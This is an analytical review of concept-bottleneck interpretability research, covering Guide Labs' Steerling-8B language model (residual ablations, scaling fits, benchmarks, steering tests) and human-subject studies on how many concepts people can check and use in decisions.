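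The first result is weaker evidence than it seems that capacity is not the limit, because the extra concepts added less capacity than their number suggests. To save memory, Guide Labs writes the matrix of discovered vectors as a product of two thin matrices, *U* = *AB*, where *B* has only 256 rows. Every *û* is then a combination of those 256 rows, however many discovered concepts there are, so raising their number from 101,196 to 168,660 added units but no new directions.

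The compression experiment is a better test of capacity. Full-size vectors let *û* reach all 2,304 dimensions of the smaller model's hidden state, and the concepts then contributed more to each prediction. Language ability stayed the same because the residual had already been supplying the information that the compressed vectors could not represent. At the size of Steerling-8B, compression makes the matrix about 15 times smaller, and Guide Labs decided this was worth having the concepts contribute less to each prediction.

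Removing the residual comes closest to measuring how much ability a model loses with a real concept layer. Ability fell clearly, and the number of units cannot explain the loss, because the layer had far more units than the hidden state. The named concepts describe topics and style, and the discovered ones could reach only 256 directions, so much of the information in the hidden state may have been unable to pass through the layer. Removing the residual while using full-size discovered vectors would show how much of the loss came from compression, but the experiments changed only one setting at a time.

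Other results from Guide Labs make the residual seem less important. Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without the stricter module, and average accuracy on five language tests was almost the same. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. That model was trained with residual dropout and on far more text, which may explain why removing the residual hurt it less than training without one hurt a small model. The near-equal results of the stricter design are harder to reconcile with the later experiment.

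The teacher forcing result repeats a pattern from image models. When the small model relied entirely on its own concept predictions, it predicted text just as well, but its concept vectors matched their names much less closely. Guide Labs used teacher forcing half the time during pretraining and phased it out only in the last stage, after which the match with names was 3.77.

### Four families of models

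To test whether the concept module reduces performance more in larger models, Guide Labs trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each family and each of four compute budgets, the company trained several model sizes and found the one with the lowest loss. It then fitted power laws to these best models. The best number of parameters grows as *C* to the power α_P, and the lowest loss changes as *C* to the power α_L, where *C* is training compute.

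| Family | α_P | α_L | Estimated limit of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.528 | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 | −0.072 | 1.942 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the module's effect as a small, fixed offset in the exponents and conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. The offset in α_L is −0.010 for next-token models and −0.019 for diffusion models. In α_P, it is +0.093 and −0.129 respectively, so the module does not have a consistent effect on the best model size.

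The word "fixed" adds little, because the exponents of any two power laws differ by a constant. If that difference isn't zero, the ratio between the losses changes with compute. Taken literally, these fits imply that models with concepts improve faster and eventually overtake ordinary ones. The estimated limits imply the same, since they suggest that adding the module would cut a next-token model's lowest achievable loss by about a third.

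Neither is plausible, and the paper gives a likely reason. The concept list has the same length at every size, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. This overhead shrinks as the concept models grow, which makes their loss fall faster. The runs are therefore good evidence that the penalty did not grow over the range tested, but a poor basis for estimating its size in a large model.

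The training budgets also cover a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. They run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50, and differ by a factor of at most 31 within any one family. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 2.61 predicted from the small models. This difference of 0.11 nats means that its perplexity, the effective number of equally likely choices per token, was about 12% higher than predicted.

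### Comparison with other 8-billion-parameter models

At full size, Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models rather than with a standard model of the same size trained on the same text. The six comparison models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Across seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% and the other models averaged 57.8%. Steerling-8B's average is about 11% lower in relative terms, which the paper describes as "within approximately 10%". The best of the six, OLMo 2, averaged 67.3%.

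Steerling-8B scored higher than two of the comparison models, LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%). Its lead came from mathematics, where it solved 44.4% of the school-level problems in GSM8K and LLaMA2 solved 13.1%. On the five other benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 61.8%, while both of these models averaged about 64%. Guide Labs had added mathematical text in the last stage of training, which raised the GSM8K score by 30 points. The training data therefore affected this comparison at least as much as the concept module did.

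These results rule out a severe loss of ability, but they cannot distinguish a modest loss caused by the module from the effects of differences in data, compute and training method. For example, an early decision to mask an increasing share of the text, which was unrelated to concepts, lowered scores on two benchmarks during pretraining.

### How much of a prediction runs through concepts

The paper measures the concept share of a token's logit as

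(|*W*ᵧ · *k̂*| + |*W*ᵧ · *û*|) / (|*W*ᵧ · *k̂*| + |*W*ᵧ · *û*| + |*W*ᵧ · ε|)

The finished Steerling-8B averages 87.6%. The release announcement reports a figure of over 84% and presents it as a sign that editing concepts will change the model's behavior.

The figure overstates how much a reader can understand, because it counts named and discovered concepts together. A model could score 90% with the named concepts contributing almost nothing. Summing absolute values can also inflate the figure when contributions cancel. If the named concepts add 6 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 11/12, or 92%, yet the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. Reporting the named share separately, and testing the model with only its named concepts switched on, would show more directly how much a reader can understand.

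As compute increased across the scaling runs, the concept share rose and the concept vectors matched their names more closely. Errors in detecting concepts fell, as did the correlation between the named and discovered parts. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the named and discovered parts more distinct, while more training text brought the concept vectors closer to their names.

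Steerling-8B only partly followed these trends. Its concept share was below the predicted 91.9%, and its match with names was 3.77 instead of 3.87, but the correlation between named and discovered parts was lower than predicted. During pretraining, concept detection slowly worsened after an early improvement, and the correlation rose sharply in the final third of the run, so more compute alone evidently does not preserve concept quality. Guide Labs attributes the rise in correlation to heavy masking and reduced teacher forcing.

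### Whether the named concepts drive the output

A forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The backbone might predict the next word without using those concepts, while still activating the ones that match the labels.

Because the output layer is linear, each named concept's term is a real part of the logit, and removing it while everything else stays fixed changes the logit by exactly that amount. But the name may not describe everything the vector does. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. In one of their experiments, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing from the logits made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely,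 so the concept had been suppressing them. They now subtract only the concept's positive contributions.

Steering provides further evidence. To push the model towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers of the network. In Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, this raised the average score for the presence of the target concept from 0.015 to 0.783 over 100 concepts, while text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. That test did not try simply asking for the concept in the prompt. The later paper did, with another language model scoring the text from 0 to 2:

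| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the last training stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The concept vectors clearly influence the text, although prompting balanced concept and quality about as well. After pretraining, however, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. Guide Labs then trained the model directly to respond to injections, with one loss that rewards a rise in the concept's score after an injection and another that rewards words typical of the concept. Good steering after this training shows that the model has learned to respond to injections, but it is weaker evidence that the same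 concepts drive the model's ordinary predictions. The test after pretraining is more informative on that question.

The independent test gave a negative result. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent action. For each kind of hazard, they changed the scores of the 20 named concepts most associated with correct detection. On the cases written by physicians, the best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Doing the same to random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.84).

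Basu and colleagues report that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, which leaves about 27 active concepts out of 33,732. The design allows only 32, so this sparsity is normal and doesn't support their suggestion that the concepts contribute too little to matter. There are better reasons to doubt that the test measured steering. It was run on a base model with no training in following instructions, which could barely do the task, flagging 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. If the model had answered every physician-written case again at random with the same detection rate, it would have corrected about 30 missed hazards and lost about 30 detections, much like the result for random concepts.

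The choice of concepts was also weak. Average activations of the chosen concepts differed by only 0.002 between detected and missed hazards, so many of these concepts may have had little to do with medical danger. A fairer test would choose concepts by name and use a task the model can already do.

Basu and colleagues also steered an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, along a direction computed from its hidden states after training. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. Built-in concepts therefore offered no advantage for correcting mistakes in this study, but the comparison does not isolate their effect because Qwen was already better at the task before steering.

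## Studies with people: how many concepts a reader can use

A concept layer lowers a model's accuracy but lets a person check and correct its predictions. Most evidence for that benefit comes from simulations that use the dataset's labels in place of a person. In the few studies with real people, readers recognised a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew, and even a list of six concepts improved their decisions only slightly.

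### Checking 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Later papers often repeat an upper limit of 32 concepts. The limit comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), for which Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw ten photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups were given lists of 8, 16 or 32 objects and marked which ones were present in each photograph. Their marks were converted on screen into scores for four types of scene, using a weighted sum like that of a linear label predictor, and they then chose the type they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example pictures for each type instead of concepts.

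| Explanation | Concepts present that people spotted | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The last column for the concept groups shows how often a person's marks gave the highest score to the model's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which correct marks would produce that result, so any shortfall from 100% comes from misjudged objects. People with 32 concepts spent 1.4 seconds on each, compared with 2.2 seconds for those with eight, so haste may explain part of the drop in recognition.

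The limit of 32 concepts comes from participants' preferences. Longer lists did not make people noticeably worse at predicting the model's answer. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, then chose the length they liked best. The most popular choice was 16 (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that developers debugging a model may accept longer lists than these participants did.

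The participants also had to find the concepts themselves, whereas a concept bottleneck model supplies estimates for a person to check. Checking might be faster, but it might lead people to accept wrong estimates.

Later work has mostly adopted the limit without testing it again. For example, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compares its explanations against the limit and reports that most contain eight concepts or fewer. It also cites eight as the length at which people were most accurate. But accuracy was just 1.2 points higher with eight concepts than with 32, and individual scores had a standard deviation of more than 20 points, so the data do not show that eight is the best length.

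### Doctors and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions using a concept model with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". The model diagnosed seven of the ten correctly, and the participants averaged 78%. All the participants could see and change the concepts, so the study had no comparison group working without them.

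Seven of the doctors changed concept values, 93 times in total, but only 14 of those changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but the model's diagnoses did not become more accurate. Nearly half of the changes looked like exploration, such as moving a slider partway to see what would happen. Simulated corrections leave out this exploration because they always replace a prediction with the true value.

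Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. With an accurate model, players who saw its concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its suggestions. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. A one-sided test across both models gave *p* = 0.042, equivalent to about 0.08 in a two-sided test. Changing concepts brought no significant further gain, but with 13 players in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

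### Deciding with six concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They analysed decisions by 705 people, of whom 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent and 342 told two species of sparrow apart. Each model had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. Bogani and colleagues chose six to keep the mental effort low, citing Ramaswamy and colleagues.

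Each participant classified ten items with one of four kinds of support. When the screen showed concepts, the ones the model had detected were in blue boxes and the others in grey boxes. In the interactive version, clicking a box switched the concept on or off and updated the model's prediction.

| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
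| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

By design, the model was right on eight of each person's ten items, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%. People who saw concepts scored only two or three points higher than that. Every kind of support was significantly better than none on emails, but only the two versions with concepts were significantly better on sparrows. Neither of these versions was significantly better than the label alone on either task, so the overall scores do not establish that showing concepts helped more than showing only the label.

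There is better evidence that concepts help people resist the model's mistakes. People who could see but not change the concepts were right on 68% of the emails that the model misclassified, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.047). The groups did not differ significantly on misclassified sparrows.

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. On sparrows, they switched 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and on emails, they switched 22% and 9%. But they left two thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts alone, though they had only six concepts to check. More than a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

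On sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, changing concepts made no difference to accuracy. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, the interactive group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (*p* = 0.049).

That comparison is no longer randomised, and people who click may also look harder at the bird. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not raise accuracy on emails, so self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because looking harder may help more with spotting a visible stripe than with judging an email's tone.

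Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actually interact with the model. The evidence for the first two conditions comes from comparing two tasks that differ in many other ways. The sparrow task was unusually favourable to a concept model because the researchers picked photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the concept labels by hand. A model covering more species would need more concepts, which the researchers expect would increase the mental effort of using it.

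### Trust in a list of reasons

In a study described in *Clarity*, 50 people judged explanations from eight bird models. For each photograph, they saw the concepts the model had used (up to 70) and how much each contributed to the prediction. They then rated, from −2 to 2, how likely the model was to be right. Each model's trust score was its average rating.

Trust rose with precision, the share of displayed concepts that annotators had marked as present (correlation 0.94). Trust correlated less strongly with how few concepts a model used (0.63), and that correlation was not statistically significant. The choice of models may explain part of the high correlation with precision. Models trained on concept labels had an average trust score of 0.79, while those that took their concepts from an image–text model averaged −0.03, so any property that separates these two groups would correlate strongly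 with trust.

A trust score also doesn't measure whether people trusted the model more when it was right than when it was wrong. The correlation between trust and the models' accuracy was −0.47, which could easily be chance with only eight models. It is still a reason for caution, because a list of correct concepts might persuade people to trust a wrong answer. Comparing each rating with whether the model was right on that photograph would test this.

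### Naming 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B, the language model from Guide Labs, has far more named concepts than anyone could check one by one, and another language model wrote most of the names. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company therefore tested whether the names make sense to people. For each concept *c*, it listed the words *w* that are unusually common in texts labelled with it, ranked by

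lift(*w*, *c*) = *p*(*w* | *c*) / *p*(*w*)

If "oven" were 20 times as common in texts labelled "dessert" as in all texts, its lift would be 20.

Nine people saw such word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They wrote their own name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. Of these ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, and 17% were 1 or 2. Agreement was moderate. The intraclass correlation was 0.43, so differences between the concepts accounted for about 43% of the variation in ratings, and disagreement between raters for the rest. For 53% of the concepts, all the raters agreed on whether the words were coherent.

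Eight people then rated how well several names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other raters averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs chose them, so the raters did not give high scores to every plausible name.

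Guide Labs says the study supports its naming method but does not certify each concept. It adds that some concepts need expert knowledge, and that raters judged the names against word lists instead of full documents. The 34 concepts are also only 0.1% of the library.

Another limit is that the words came from labelled training texts, not from the trained model. A high rating therefore means that "dessert" is a good name for a set of texts, but the model's vector for "dessert" could still encode something else. The labels are also imperfect, since a language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average. The human relevance ratings covered only small samples from earlier stages.

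Judging a concept's name is also much easier than following a model's decision. Steerling-8B can use up to 32 named concepts for a single token, the limit that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed for a whole explanation. An answer of 100 tokens could involve up to 3,200 contributions from named concepts and 12,800 from unnamed ones. None of the raters tried to predict the model's output or find the cause of an error from its concepts.

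### Readable lists and accurate models

*Clarity* also measured how accuracy on CUB changes with the number of concepts used per photograph. The model scored all 312 original attributes but passed only the highest-scoring ones to the label predictor. For the last row, it instead passed every concept that scored above a very low threshold.

| Concepts used per photograph | Species accuracy | Share of used concepts marked as present |
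|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.6% | 80.3% |
| 8 | 34.1% | 75.4% |
| 16 | 47.8% | 67.6% |
| 32 | 60.7% | 54.7% |
| 64 | 70.8% | 38.3% |
| About 298 | 81.1% | 10.6% |

The model was 47 points less accurate with eight concepts per photograph than with nearly all the concepts, and still 20 points less accurate with 32. The share of correct concepts must fall in the longest lists, because annotators marked only about 30 attributes on a typical photograph.

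Choosing the concepts more cleverly recovers most of the accuracy. The best model in *Clarity* used about 11 concepts per photograph and identified 77.5% of the birds, but annotators had marked only 54% of those concepts as present, so nearly half the reasons given to a reader would be wrong. Because the model was trained on the species labels and chose its concepts from the image, the choice itself can also reveal the species, as in a side channel.

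Models that limit the number of effective concepts (NEC) can produce short explanations even with a wide layer. But a reader who sees only the concepts a model used cannot notice one that it missed, such as a striped chest. To find such mistakes, the reader has to check the absent concepts too. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants took 1.4 seconds per concept with 32 concepts. At that pace, checking the 112 standard bird concepts would take nearly three minutes per photograph, and checking the 4,751 concepts that Tapli and colleagues used for ImageNet100 would take almost two hours.

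None of these studies varied the width of a concept layer and measured both the model's accuracy and how well people used it. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the length of the explanation but kept the same scene classifier, so its accuracy stayed the same. *Clarity* measured accuracy at several lengths, but its participants rated models that differed in other ways too. Furby and colleagues and Bogani and colleagues used one fixed list of concepts for each task.

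A wider layer could therefore help or harm people's decisions, since the model would give better suggestions but people might catch fewer of its mistakes. To find out, researchers could train the same bird model with 6, 12, 24 and 48 concepts and randomly assign people to one of the four versions. Each version would also need a group that sees only the predicted label, to separate the benefit of reading the concepts from the benefit of a more accurate model.
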